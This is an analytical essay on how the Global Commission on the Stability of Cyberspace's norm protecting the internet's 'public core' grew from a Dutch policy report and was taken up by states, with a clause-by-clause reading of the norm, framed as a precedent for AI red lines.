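# How cyberspace norms drafted by nongovernmental commissions were adopted by states, and what this means for AI red lines

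## Cyber norms and what counts as adoption

In international politics, a norm is a shared expectation about how states or others should behave. Cyber norms are expectations about conduct on computer networks, such as which systems governments should leave alone or what one government owes another after an attack. Diplomats negotiated the main set at the United Nations, but other proposals came from outside government. In November 2017, for example, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), a body of former officials, engineers and academics, called on states and private actors not to damage the "public core" of the internet, meaning the infrastructure and protocols that the whole network depends on. By 2021 that text, or something close to it, had appeared in a French-led declaration, an EU law and two UN reports.

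Scientists and campaigners now want governments to accept AI red lines, which are prohibitions on specific AI capabilities, behaviours or uses that no developer or state should violate. The public core norm looks like an encouraging precedent for them, though how encouraging depends a good deal on what states did when they "adopted" it, since adoption can mean very different things.

### Norms and treaty rules

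A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, so if one of them breaks a rule, the state it injured can demand that it stop and repair the harm. Breaking a norm has no such legal consequence, but other governments can object, or cite the norm when they publicly blame someone for an attack, and the offender may care about its reputation.

The standard term in UN cyber diplomacy is "voluntary, non-binding norms". The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), written by government-appointed experts, says that such norms set a standard of responsible behaviour and let other countries judge what a state is doing and what it intends. It adds that norms do not forbid anything that international law allows.

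*Parabasis* (Tikk and Kerttunen, 2018) describes two camps in the UN talks. One insists on a treaty with clear red lines, and Russia has pressed for a new legal instrument since 1998. The other thinks the UN Charter and existing international law are enough. Both camps can accept a voluntary norm because it commits neither to the other's view. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) points out a practical attraction too: many governments and firms, particularly in the West, find treaty-making too slow for this field, and a political agreement does not have to pass the US Senate.

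Finnemore, a political scientist who advised the GCSC, argues that a norm exists only when a relevant group shares the expectation, so drafting a good rule and announcing it does not create one. In her example, American complaints about commercial espionage did not amount to a norm, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. A norm must also specify who should do what. "Information ought to be free" is a principle because it assigns no duty to anyone. The GCSC's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), concedes that declaring behaviour normative "does not make it so". Strictly, then, a commission can publish only a proposed norm, although almost everyone calls these proposals norms.

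### The eleven UN norms of 2015

A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small group of state-appointed experts that reports by consensus, so any member can block the report. The 2015 group had experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, and agreed on 11 norms.

Three of the 11 are restraints. States should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online, should not damage critical infrastructure, and should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. The other eight call for positive conduct:

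- cooperating to keep networks stable;
- weighing all the relevant information after an incident;
- sharing information and prosecuting criminal and terrorist use;
- respecting human rights online;
- protecting one's own critical infrastructure;
- answering requests for help from a state under attack;
- keeping the supply chain for digital products sound;
- encouraging people to report software vulnerabilities.

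Norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, matters most for what follows. It holds that no state should "conduct or knowingly support" information and communications technology activity that violates the state's obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". The United States had promoted this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*.

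The reference to international law is a carve-out, wording that leaves some conduct permitted so that states can accept the rest. A government that believes its operation is lawful, such as a wartime strike on a power station that supplies an army, can argue that 13(f) does not cover it. Each state also decides for itself what counts as "critical infrastructure", as all UN members acknowledged in the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021). The GCSC doubted that the phrase covered the core of the internet, because many people take it to mean utilities and services such as power, communications and banking.

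In December 2015 the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all member states to be guided by the report. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) found no state on record as explicitly opposing the report's 11 norms during the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, although some delegations questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness.

### Routing, names, certificates and cables

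The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks whose operators have agreed to carry one another's traffic. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find routes for that traffic. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers choose paths from the announcements they receive. BGP does not check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced a route to YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours much of the world could not reach the site.

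The domain name system (DNS) turns a name people can remember into a numerical address routers can use. A lookup works down a hierarchy. The root servers point to the operator of, say, .org, and that operator points to the server that holds the address. Anyone who corrupts a high level of the hierarchy can misdirect people in any country who look for a name below it. Computers along the way keep copies of recent answers, which reduces the effect of a short outage but also lets a false answer persist.

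Certificates let a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website and not an impostor's. A company or agency called a certificate authority vouches for the site with a digital signature. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and any authority on the list can generally vouch for any site, so weak security at one authority puts users of every site at risk. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false Google certificate, which someone then used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

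Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. When one breaks, operators reroute the traffic over the others, and connections may slow down in countries far from the break. A country with a single cable can lose most of its service.

All four are on the GCSC's list of what the public core contains, together with software and data centres. The case for a separate norm is that they fit norm 13(f) badly. Norm 13(f) works most naturally when one state attacks something that another state has designated as critical, such as its power grid. A false route or a forged certificate can hurt people in third countries that neither the attacker nor the victim had in mind, and no single government can designate the global routing system as its own.

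### The opening in 2017

In 2015, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) wrote that "additional norms could be developed over time". The next GGE, which had 25 members and met in 2016 and 2017, was the natural place to develop them, but it ended in June 2017 without consensus and so without a report.

*The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL), traces the breakdown to a legal dispute over paragraph 34 of the draft. That paragraph dealt with self-defence, international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war), and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop). In *Explanation of Position*, the US expert, Michele Markoff (2017), wanted clear statements that all three apply in cyberspace. She concluded that governments unwilling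 to say so believed they were free to act there without limits.

The objectors gave other reasons. According to The Cipher Brief, experts from Russia, China and Cuba feared that the word "self-defense" would militarise cyberspace and favour states with strong cyber forces, since weaker states could not exercise the right. In Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the international lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul argued instead that no international lawyer could deny that the three bodies of law apply, so the refusal had to be political. They may be right about the law, but the worry about unequal capabilities may still have been sincere.

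Observers disagreed about how serious the failure was. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that month that the process seemed to have reached a dead end. Tikk and Kerttunen, who had advised the Estonian and Finnish experts in the group, saw it as one inconclusive round in a long series and predicted another, and the General Assembly did create two new groups in 2018. Markoff's own statement also supports their view where norms are concerned, because she credited the group with reaching common understandings on how to carry them out. But without a report, that work had no official standing, and no UN group on the subject met again until June 2019.

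That left two years in which anyone proposing a new norm had no UN group to take it to. Western governments, as Tikk and Kerttunen note, were already backing commissions and conferences that operated apart from intergovernmental negotiation, including the GCSC. The GCSC existed before the breakdown; Finnemore had drafted her paper for its Munich meeting in February 2017, four months earlier. But the breakdown probably made the commission's proposals more valuable. Digital Watch (2017), in its November briefing, reported the continuing search for venues and the GCSC's call to protect the public core in the same paragraph.

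### Norm entrepreneurs, commissions and Track II

A norm entrepreneur is someone who tries to persuade others that a kind of conduct is wrong, or required, before most of them think so. Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, was one when he proposed rules for war in 1863. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) describes the life cycle of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to win over an initial group of states. In the second, the "norm cascade", other states follow. In the third, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. A norm reaches the tipping point between the first two stages when a critical mass of states has agreed to it. Many norms may never get that far, and Finnemore suspects that failure may be the most common outcome.

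In a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) sort the bodies working on cyber norms into UN groups, expert commissions, industry coalitions and multistakeholder collectives, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. The GCSC is an expert commission. It invited public comments and published its proposals under its own name, and anyone could quote, sign or ignore them.

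People often confuse commissions with Track II dialogues because former officials staff both. Track II dialogues are unofficial, closed-door talks between people from rival states, typically scholars and retired diplomats and officers. Participants can try out ideas that their governments could not raise in a formal negotiation, and they report back privately. Many dialogues publish nothing, or only a short joint statement. Officials in a rival capital may listen to proposals from a closed dialogue that they would ignore from a public commission. But the influence of a dialogue is much harder to trace. Researchers can compare the wording of a commission's proposal with a later declaration, while for a private conversation they usually have to rely on what the participants remember or choose to tell.

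### Six levels of adoption

A government can take up an outside proposal to very different degrees. The examples below concern an imaginary country, Ruritania, and an imaginary commission's norm against damaging undersea cables.

| Level | What the state does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | Refers to the proposal without committing itself | Ruritania's ambassador tells a UN meeting that the commission's idea is interesting. |
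| 2. Endorsement | Supports a text that someone else wrote | Ruritania's foreign minister signs a declaration that includes the cable norm. |
| 3. Restatement | Puts the norm into a text of its own | Ruritania's cyber strategy promises, in its own wording, to leave cables alone. |
| 4. Codification | Writes the norm into law | Ruritania's parliament makes it a crime to damage a cable. |
| 5. Implementation | Changes how its agencies work | Ruritania's navy takes cables off its target lists. |
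| 6. Compliance | Keeps to the norm when that is costly | In a war, Ruritania's navy could cut an enemy's cable and does not. |

Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) draw a similar distinction in their study of international organisations, separating an organisation's first reference to a norm from its first full policy on it. The GCSC distinguishes adoption from implementation, and counts legislation and military doctrine as part of implementation. Law should still be kept separate from practice, because a state can accept a legal commitment without following it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which has signed the UN convention on discrimination against women. A law can also fail to cover the people the norm was meant for. Ruritania's new crime, for example, might apply to fishing crews but exempt the navy. States also need not reach the levels in order, since a government may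 comply with a norm it has never mentioned.

Writers often say that states adopted a norm when the record shows only the first or second level. For example, they routinely describe the 2015 norms as adopted, which is true in the sense that 20 experts agreed on a text. For the 170 or so member states with no expert in the room, the General Assembly's resolution was an endorsement. Signing the Paris Call, the French-led declaration of 2018, is also an endorsement. *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a German Marshall Fund brief produced with Microsoft, acknowledges that the Call has no mechanism to press signatories to observe its principles and no tool to track whether they do. Endorsing the same words again may add little. When UN members repeated norm 13(f) verbatim in 2021, ICT4Peace (2021), a foundation that follows these talks, asked whether "sheer repetition" would make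 anyone respect it more, given the growing number of reports of states attacking critical infrastructure.

Compliance is the hardest level to establish. A state that has never cut a cable may be following the norm, or it may have lacked a reason or the means to cut one. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in what governments feel obliged to explain. For example, the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, which it would not have done if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. Such explanations are good evidence that a norm exists but no evidence that it has changed what a government does, and Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately measure a norm's existence separately from its effect on behaviour.

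## How a Dutch policy idea became an international commission's project

In its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference with the Public Core* (2021), the GCSC credited two earlier sources for its norm, a 2006 charter by a civil society network and a 2015 report by Dennis Broeders, a Dutch professor of technology and society. Broeders's report supplied the name, the argument and the proposal for a norm, while the charter contributed some vocabulary at most. The Dutch foreign ministry then took the idea to the UN while helping to set up the GCSC, which later made the idea widely known.

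### The charter of 2006

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of civil society groups. Its members and partners first drafted an Internet Rights Charter at workshops on four continents in 2001 and 2002. In recommendations to a UN summit in November 2005, APC (2005) called the internet a "global public good" and argued that access to it should be a public provision. A year later APC revised the charter to include that claim and a new section on internet governance.

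In that section APC asked for decentralised management of the internet's core resources, and for the protocols "at the core of the internet" to stay open to anyone at no cost. It warned that national intranets, content filtering and surveillance could fragment the network. The section does not contain the phrase "public core" or any rule against attacking infrastructure. APC was listing users' rights rather than proposing a norm of restraint, which would specify what states should leave alone.

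Broeders does not list the charter in his bibliography. The charter may have entered the GCSC's account through the commission's members, one of whom, Anriette Esterhuysen, had led APC for many years. So the charter is a forerunner of the norm, but there is little sign that it was a source.

### Broeders's argument

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, from its Dutch initials) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy. On 31 March 2015 it presented a report on the public core to the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, about two weeks before The Hague hosted a ministerial conference on cyberspace. Broeders, who had led the project team, published an English version later that year.

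*The public core of the Internet* (Broeders, 2015) borrows a distinction from Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance. She separates governance *of* the internet, which keeps its addresses, protocols and traffic exchange working, from governance *using* the internet, which uses the same infrastructure for some other purpose, such as blocking content. Two American anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, were examples of the second kind. They would have let the US government make infringing websites unreachable by interfering with the domain name system, which Broeders thinks would have put the stability of the whole system at risk. Both bills failed after protests by engineers, internet companies and users.

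Security agencies worried him more. Some weakened technical standards or built back doors into commercial products. Some also bought and hoarded "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws still unknown to the maker. Because everyone uses much the same software, a government that keeps a flaw secret to attack foreigners also leaves its own citizens exposed.

Broeders bases his case for a norm on states' incentives. A state that tampers with the core gets the benefit itself, perhaps a blocked website or useful intelligence, while the initial harm is spread across users everywhere. Each government therefore has a reason to interfere, but if enough of them do, the network becomes less reliable for all, including those governments. Broeders concludes that states should treat the core as a global public good, meaning something that benefits everyone and that states can preserve only by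 cooperating.

Economists usually reserve the label "public good" for things from which nobody can be excluded, and people can be cut off from the internet. Broeders concedes in a note that economists would call it a "club good", and he settles for "impure global public good". This does not hurt the argument much, because the case for a norm rests on damage spreading to third parties. A bigger weakness is that most of the harm he was writing about had not happened yet, and he grants that any damage to the core so far had been largely incidental. The urgency came from a forecast that within about five years many more states, some of them authoritarian, would have advanced cyber capabilities and might all conclude that the core was a legitimate target.

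### The three recommendations

Broeders made three recommendations for Dutch diplomacy:

1. Work for an international standard that makes the internet's main protocols and infrastructure a neutral zone, where governments may not interfere for the sake of national interests.
2. Separate internet security, which is about keeping the network healthy, from national security, and give the two jobs to different organisations.
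3. Bring more parties into cyber diplomacy, above all undecided states and large internet companies.

The neutral zone would require governments only to leave the core alone. They could go on disagreeing about censorship, copyright and surveillance, and would keep their powers over much of what happens online. Broeders sometimes says the core needs protection from "intervention" and sometimes only from "unwarranted" or "improper" intervention, which leaves open who decides what is warranted.

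The second recommendation follows from how computer emergency response teams work. They share information across borders because they trust one another to care about the network as a whole. If a team also serves an intelligence agency, its foreign partners have good reason to stop sharing.

As for the third, Broeders thought that talks among Western allies could sharpen the wording of a norm but that the real gains would come from talks with other countries. He pointed to two other researchers' list of thirty "swing states", including Brazil, India and South Africa, which had not yet settled their position on internet governance and had enough influence to matter.

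He advised against starting with a treaty, because negotiators tend to settle for the weakest terms everyone will accept. He also did not think states would accept direct international rules for their intelligence services. A norm about infrastructure would restrain those services indirectly, by putting some targets off limits. It would also give critics a benchmark for judging even governments that had never accepted it, though he did not expect it to guarantee compliance.

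He thought small states were well placed to lead because they depend on clear rules, whereas great powers may benefit from unclear ones. He cited Ireland as a precedent, since it had no nuclear weapons when it made the UN General Assembly proposal that eventually led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Netherlands also had a commercial interest. Amsterdam has one of the world's largest internet exchange points, and consultants estimated the Dutch internet economy at 4 to 5.3 per cent of GDP.

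Over the next two years Broeders defended the idea at conferences around the world. He answered the two main objections in *Defining the protection of 'the public core of the internet'* (2017), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. One objection is that every server and cable landing station stands on some state's territory, so limiting what that state does with them would infringe its sovereignty. Broeders replies that protocols have no territory, and that the Rhine offers a model for the hardware. The states along the river are sovereign, but they accept joint rules because poison dumped upstream harms everyone downstream.

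The other objection is that a government puts itself at a disadvantage if it renounces attacks on the core without knowing that its rivals will do the same. Broeders answers with the security dilemma, the standard idea in international relations that when one state arms itself, others feel threatened and arm too, leaving all of them less safe. That is a good reason for states to want general restraint, but a weaker one for any single state to go first. The Rhine comparison does not help here either, because the Rhine states have a binding convention and a commission that oversees it, while Broeders was proposing a voluntary norm with no commission to oversee it.

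### From The Hague to Munich

In Appendix C of its final report, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace describes how it was founded, without mentioning the WRR report. The account begins with the Global Conference on CyberSpace, a ministerial meeting held in The Hague in April 2015. The organisers had asked a Dutch think tank, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, to run a preparatory session on international peace and security. According to the commission, much of the conference's declaration drew on that session, and the declaration called for a multistakeholder format for discussing such questions.

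The think tank then assembled a core group of supporters and funders, originally Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet. In October 2015 the ministry presented the planned commission at a UN side event. Two of the speakers, the former Dutch foreign minister Uri Rosenthal and the American security analyst James Lewis, later became commissioners.

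In August 2016 an "inception group" met at the Harvard Kennedy School. By then the EastWest Institute, a think tank based in New York, had joined the secretariat as its second organisation. The group settled the requirements for the commission's membership, structure and goals. It also wrote a mission statement, which was to develop proposals for norms and policies that would make cyberspace more stable and guide the behaviour of states and others. The GCSC opened at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017 under the patronage of Koenders, who had received the WRR report two years earlier.

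The ministry had meanwhile been promoting the public core on its own. In 2016 it held a workshop with engineers and nongovernmental organisations from several countries to prepare the Dutch position for the next UN Group of Governmental Experts. According to Broeders's Observer Research Foundation brief, the idea of defining the core by what it does, instead of listing its parts, came up at the workshop. The participants defined the aim as protecting the "general availability and integrity" of the internet's core forwarding and naming functions. The commission's norm uses nearly the same phrase, but otherwise differs considerably from Broeders's original wording.

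The Netherlands proposed the norm to the UN group, and in 2017 it made the public core a cornerstone of its international cyber strategy. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, an earlier body chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, had already made a similar appeal in 2016, urging UN members not to use cyber weapons against the internet's core infrastructure.

The Dutch proposal went no further in the UN group after the group broke up in June 2017. That month the GCSC held its first full meeting, in Tallinn, and put the public core at the top of its research agenda. The timing suited the Dutch government, but planning for the GCSC had begun in 2015, and the commission's mission statement covers much more than Broeders's idea.

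### How the commission worked

The GCSC had 28 commissioners from 16 countries. They included former ministers and security officials, internet engineers, academics, and people from human rights and development work. The first chair was Marina Kaljurand, a former Estonian foreign minister. The co-chairs at the end were Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India.

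The commissioners first looked for urgent problems that nobody else had addressed and drafted a norm for each. They then used these and existing norms to define stability in cyberspace, then to develop a general framework, and finally to make recommendations. Starting with specific norms rather than theory let them publish something within nine months of the launch.

The commission met fourteen times, nearly always alongside another conference so that it could hear from the attendees. In 2017, for example, it met at the Black Hat hacker convention in Las Vegas, and in 2019 at a meeting in Kobe of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. Eight of the meetings were in Europe, one was in Africa, in Addis Ababa, and none were in Latin America, China or Russia. The commission also took part in more than 70 other conferences and events.

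The commission had a research advisory group with an email list of over 200 experts, and it commissioned more than 20 studies. The researchers presented most of this work to the commissioners in person at "CyberStability Hearings". They came from a wider range of places than the commission met in, including Fudan University in Shanghai, the University of Buenos Aires and the Federal University of Technology in Minna, Nigeria.

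The commission released its norms in stages so that, it said, outsiders could comment throughout its work. It published the public core norm first, in November 2017, at the New Delhi meeting of the conference series that had earlier met in The Hague. A norm on election infrastructure followed in May 2018, and six more norms followed in Singapore that November. The final report came out a year later.

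The public had less say over the first norm than this suggests. The two online consultations that the commission dates in its acknowledgements, on the Singapore package and the definition of stability, ran from December 2018 to January 2019 and from August to September 2019. Both opened more than a year after the public core norm had appeared. The commission counted just over 23 outside submissions in total. It surveyed experts about what the public core should contain, but it called for the core's protection before it had finished defining it. In the Internet Society's *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, a commissioner admitted that readers who found the concept unclear "have a point", but maintained that the commissioners understood it well.

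### Was it independent, and whom did it represent?

The commission's final report lists six partners: the Dutch and French foreign ministries, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Microsoft, the Internet Society and Afilias, a company that ran domain-name registries. The sponsors included the Swiss and Estonian foreign ministries and a Japanese ministry. The report also lists Google and the African Union Commission as supporters.

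A critic could object that the commission was hardly independent, since governments and technology companies paid for it and it proposed what one of those governments already wanted. The critic could add that it was hardly global, since nine of its members were American and only one was Russian.

The GCSC defended its composition on practical grounds. Private companies and engineers design, own and operate most of cyberspace, and they are often the first to respond to an attack or identify the attacker. The founders believed that diplomats' work on norms had suffered because these companies and engineers had neither contributed to it nor accepted it. They thought a commission that included both groups would write norms that made technical sense and that operators might follow. They therefore considered the right kinds of expertise more important than a balance of countries.

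The argument explains why engineers and companies sat on the commission, but it does not show that the members were independent of its funders. Several had direct ties to them. Scott Charney, a Microsoft executive, had written on cyber norms for the company, and Olaf Kolkman worked for the Internet Society. Rosenthal had served the Dutch government as foreign minister and as special envoy for cyber policy. Bill Woodcock headed Packet Clearing House, which supported the commission and carried out its expert survey. The lists of funders give no amounts, so they don't show whether any one donor paid most of the cost.

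Yet some of the norms went against the funders' interests. One is that governments should disclose software flaws by default, which few intelligence services would welcome. Another is that software producers should put security first and fix flaws promptly, which costs companies like Microsoft money, though they need only take "reasonable steps". Members who were only serving their sponsors would probably have left both out.

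The public core norm does not provide such a test, because the Dutch government had proposed it at the UN before the commission took it up. On this norm, the GCSC was closer to a partner of Dutch diplomacy than to an outside critic. Later Dutch support therefore cannot count as a case of a commission persuading a government, and French support needs similar caution. The comparison with failed proposals covers the separate question of whether the commission changed other states' minds.

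The membership list supports much of the objection about representativeness. Sixteen of the 28 commissioners came from the United States or from European countries other than Russia. The Netherlands had three, as many as Africa and Latin America together. China and India had two each, and no Arab country had any. American influence came through people and companies, since no US government agency is on the list of funders. The commission did better by Broeders's standard of reaching beyond the Western camp. It had members from India, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Malaysia, though usually only one from each.

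The Chinese and Russian members could explain how a proposal might sound in Beijing or Moscow and object to wording that would fail there, but they sat as individuals and could not commit their governments. The same was true of the Americans. Sitting as individuals probably made it easier for the commissioners to agree on a text in 2017, when the government experts at the UN could not, but it also meant that states still had to be persuaded.

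## What the public core norm says, clause by clause

The public core norm is one sentence long. The final version, from November 2019, applies to governments and private actors alike. They should not "conduct" or "knowingly allow" any activity if it "intentionally and substantially damages" the internet's public core, meaning its "general availability or integrity", "and therefore the stability of cyberspace". Most of these phrases limit the norm in ways that suit governments. The commission's definition of the public core, published separately, is far longer than the norm and has grown over time.

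### Five texts in four years

Broeders's report (WRR, 2015) asked for a neutral zone around the internet's main protocols and infrastructure to protect them against "unwarranted interference". In July 2016 the Dutch foreign ministry and Clingendael, a think tank in The Hague, brought experts together to turn the idea into a rule that diplomats could negotiate. Olaf Kolkman, the Internet Society engineer who became a commissioner, quotes the resulting draft in his chapter of *Protecting the Public Core of the Internet* (2024). Under it, a state should not intentionally damage the "extraterritorial availability or integrity" of the internet's "core forwarding and naming functions".

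The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace published its first version of the norm in New Delhi, in the *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). Six months later, in Bratislava, it kept the norm's wording and issued a *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018). The commission's final report changed both the wording and the definition.

| Version | Whom it addresses | What it rules out | What it protects | Reservation |
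|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broeders, 2015 | Governments | Interference for national interests | Main protocols and infrastructure | In some passages, only "unwarranted" interference counts |
| Dutch draft, July 2016 | States | Intentional damage to "extraterritorial" availability or integrity | Core forwarding and naming functions | Rights and obligations under international law |
| New Delhi, November 2017 | States and non-state actors | Intentional and substantial damage to general availability or integrity | Routing, domain names, certificates and cables, as examples | "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" |
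| Bratislava, May 2018 | Same | Same | Four categories, described in detail | Same |
| Final report, November 2019 | Same | Same | Six categories, now with software, data centres and wireless | No such clause, but the commentary permits limited operations |

"Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" is a saving clause: the norm takes away no existing legal right. A state that damaged part of the core in self-defence, or while attacking a military target in a war, could have cited it. The clause also kept the commission out of the dispute over self-defence and countermeasures that had broken up the UN group five months earlier. Governments on either side could read their own view of the law into it.

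Dropping the clause in 2019 probably made little legal difference, because a voluntary norm cannot cancel a legal right. But the New Delhi version included its reservation in the norm itself, while the final report puts its main one, on limited operations, in the background text. A diplomat who copies only the norm will therefore omit it.

The sentence does not mention war or peace, but at least one person working on it thought of it as a peacetime norm. Bill Woodcock chaired the commission's working group on what to protect. In *GCSC critical infrastructure protection questions*, a 2017 thread on a network operators' mailing list, he wrote that militaries refuse to let anyone else tell them how to behave at war, and that the norm was an effort to govern what they do the rest of the time.

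### States and everyone else

Broeders and the Dutch draft addressed only governments. The commission added non-state actors. Woodcock explained on a Swiss operators' list that the original goal was to protect civilian infrastructure from government attacks, but the drafters also wanted governments to use their domestic laws to discourage residents from taking part in such attacks. He said the diplomats involved agreed that the addition was not a "poison pill" that would put governments off.

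Because the norm names non-state actors as well as states, a government can present itself as an enforcer and not only as a potential violator. The commission did not expect to influence criminals, who ignore laws and would ignore norms. In its final report, it explained that it had companies in mind, such as hacking victims that want permission to "hack back" and might hit a hospital whose computers the attacker had taken over.

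Two years later the commission again emphasized states. Its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021) calls the text "primarily a norm of restraint", directed largely at states, on the ground that state-backed or state-affiliated groups were behind the vast majority of past interference. The commission was responding to proposals that used the term "public core" to argue for more state control of the internet. If criminals are the main danger, governments seem the obvious choice to protect the core, and the commission's own wording had allowed that reading. The commission insisted that the norm concerned the misuse of the internet and gave governments no new role in running it.

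### Doing and allowing

"Conduct" covers what a state's own agencies do. "Knowingly allow" extends the norm to attacks by others that a government could stop but does not. The Dutch draft had left "support", "condone" and "allow" in brackets for negotiators to choose from, and the commission chose "allow", the broadest. Norm 13(f), the UN norm on critical infrastructure, uses "knowingly support", so a government that knowingly allowed a group on its territory to attack the domain name system, without supporting it, would breach the commission's norm but not 13(f). Another of the 2015 UN norms narrows this difference, because it calls on states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts.

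Because of the word "knowingly", a government does not violate the norm by allowing attacks it does not know about. A country with few technical staff can therefore support the norm without promising to monitor its networks, which is a reasonable concession if the aim is wide support. The word also helps a government that relies on deniable hackers, since it can always claim that it did not know what they were doing. *Protecting the Internet's Core* (Broeders and Sukumar) still treats as an open question whether states should only refrain from attacks or also have to look for threats and stop them.

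### Intentional and substantial damage

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, which are a large part of what goes wrong. Digital Watch's *IGF 2017* (2017) reports that Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and advised the commission, named configuration errors among the threats to the core at a session on the norm in December 2017. At a later session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Protecting the Public Core* (2021), Kolkman mentioned ships' anchors that cut cables. The exclusion makes sense because a norm that covered such cases would make every careless engineer a violator.

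The harder case is a deliberate operation that does more damage than planned. Suppose an intelligence agency alters a route to read one target's traffic and mistakenly takes a whole region offline. In the norm, "intentionally" modifies "damages", which suggests that the agency has not breached it, because it did not intend the outage. Broeders and his co-editors read the norm differently in their 2024 collection. They say it leaves room for some military and intelligence operations but disallows substantial damage, whether the cross-border effects are "intended or unintended". Their reading fits the norm's purpose better than its grammar. If the norm covers only intended damage, it does not address Broeders's main worry, which was that security agencies would break things as a side effect. He had conceded that most damage to the core so far was incidental.

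Because the norm uses the verb "damages", it covers results but not attempts. A failed attack does not violate it. Arguably, neither does an agency that hides a backdoor in a core router in case of a future war, although one could reply that a router with a backdoor has already lost its integrity. The commission could have written the norm to cover attempts, since its later norm on elections applies to operations "intended to disrupt" elections. Armed forces that prepare targets in advance will prefer the wording of the public core norm.

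The word "substantially" appears in neither the Dutch draft nor norm 13(f). It sets a minimum level of harm but does not specify how many users must lose service, or for how long.

### General availability, integrity and what is missing

The commission comes closest to setting a threshold in the background text of its final report, where it explains that "general availability" means that the conduct has "a substantial impact on the general population". It concludes that a state can support the norm and still carry out operations "more limited in purpose and scope", provided they have no such impact.

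This is the norm's most important exception, and the commission included it before any state asked for it. An agency may still redirect one suspect's traffic or take down one militant group's website through its domain name, and a government may still order its internet providers to return false answers for a banned site. The American anti-piracy bills that Broeders had criticised relied on the same kind of interference with domain names. A single order under them would probably have fallen below the threshold too, though thousands of orders together might not have.

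According to the 2024 collection, Dutch and Korean intelligence agencies, like those of other countries, would not want to lose the ability to watch global networks. The Dutch government could still promote the norm, partly because its later wordings leave some room for intelligence work. Some other governments still found the norm too constraining.

The explanation doesn't help much, because it defines one vague phrase with another and repeats the word "substantial" from the norm. It also doesn't say which general population counts. The Dutch draft settled this with the word "extraterritorial", which meant that only harm abroad mattered and a government could do as it liked at home. (Broeders's summary of the ministry's 2016 workshop has "general", so both words were probably in circulation.) With "general", a government that switches off the internet for its own 50 million people may be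 in breach, or may not be if the phrase means the population of the world, which is the reading that governments that use shutdowns will prefer.

"Integrity" means that data and systems are what they should be. In the Dutch draft, data have integrity if a cryptographic signature lets anyone check that nobody has changed them. The commission never defined the word, but it listed the cryptographic systems that make such checks possible. Because the norm joins availability and integrity with "or", damage to either is enough to breach it. For example, a false answer from the domain name system can breach the norm even if every connection works.

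The norm leaves out confidentiality, the third property that security engineers usually name alongside these two. An agency that taps an undersea cable and copies everything leaves the traffic available and unaltered, so mass surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 is compatible with the norm as long as the method breaks nothing else. Kolkman lists those revelations among the events that made engineers receptive to the idea of a public core, and the internet's main standards body had responded to them by classing pervasive monitoring as an attack. But diplomats were unlikely to get a ban on espionage past their intelligence services, and Broeders himself had not expected states to accept direct rules on it. The norm does offer some indirect protection, because its definition of the core covers the processes that produce cryptographic standards. An agency that secretly weakened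 a standard to read messages might therefore be in breach.

The last phrase, "and therefore the stability of cyberspace", is more likely an explanation than an extra condition, because "therefore" implies that damage to the core counts as damage to stability without further proof. If it were an extra condition, it would raise the threshold again.

### What belongs to the core

Broeders's Observer Research Foundation brief describes two ways to define the public core, by its function or by a list of its parts. The commission used both, basing the norm on a function (the general availability and integrity of the network) and writing the definition as a list of parts.

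The Bratislava definition has four categories:

- **Packet routing and forwarding.** This covers the exchange points where networks meet, the main routers of large networks, the routing protocols, and even the design and supply chain of the equipment.
- **Naming and numbering.** Here the commission put the domain name system, the registries that hand out internet addresses, and the heavily used public servers that look up names for people.
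- **Cryptographic mechanisms of security and identity.** Certificate authorities and the keys that secure transactions belong here, and so do password managers and the services that log travellers in to Wi-Fi networks.
- **Physical transmission media.** These are cables on land and under the sea, with their landing stations and supporting data centres.

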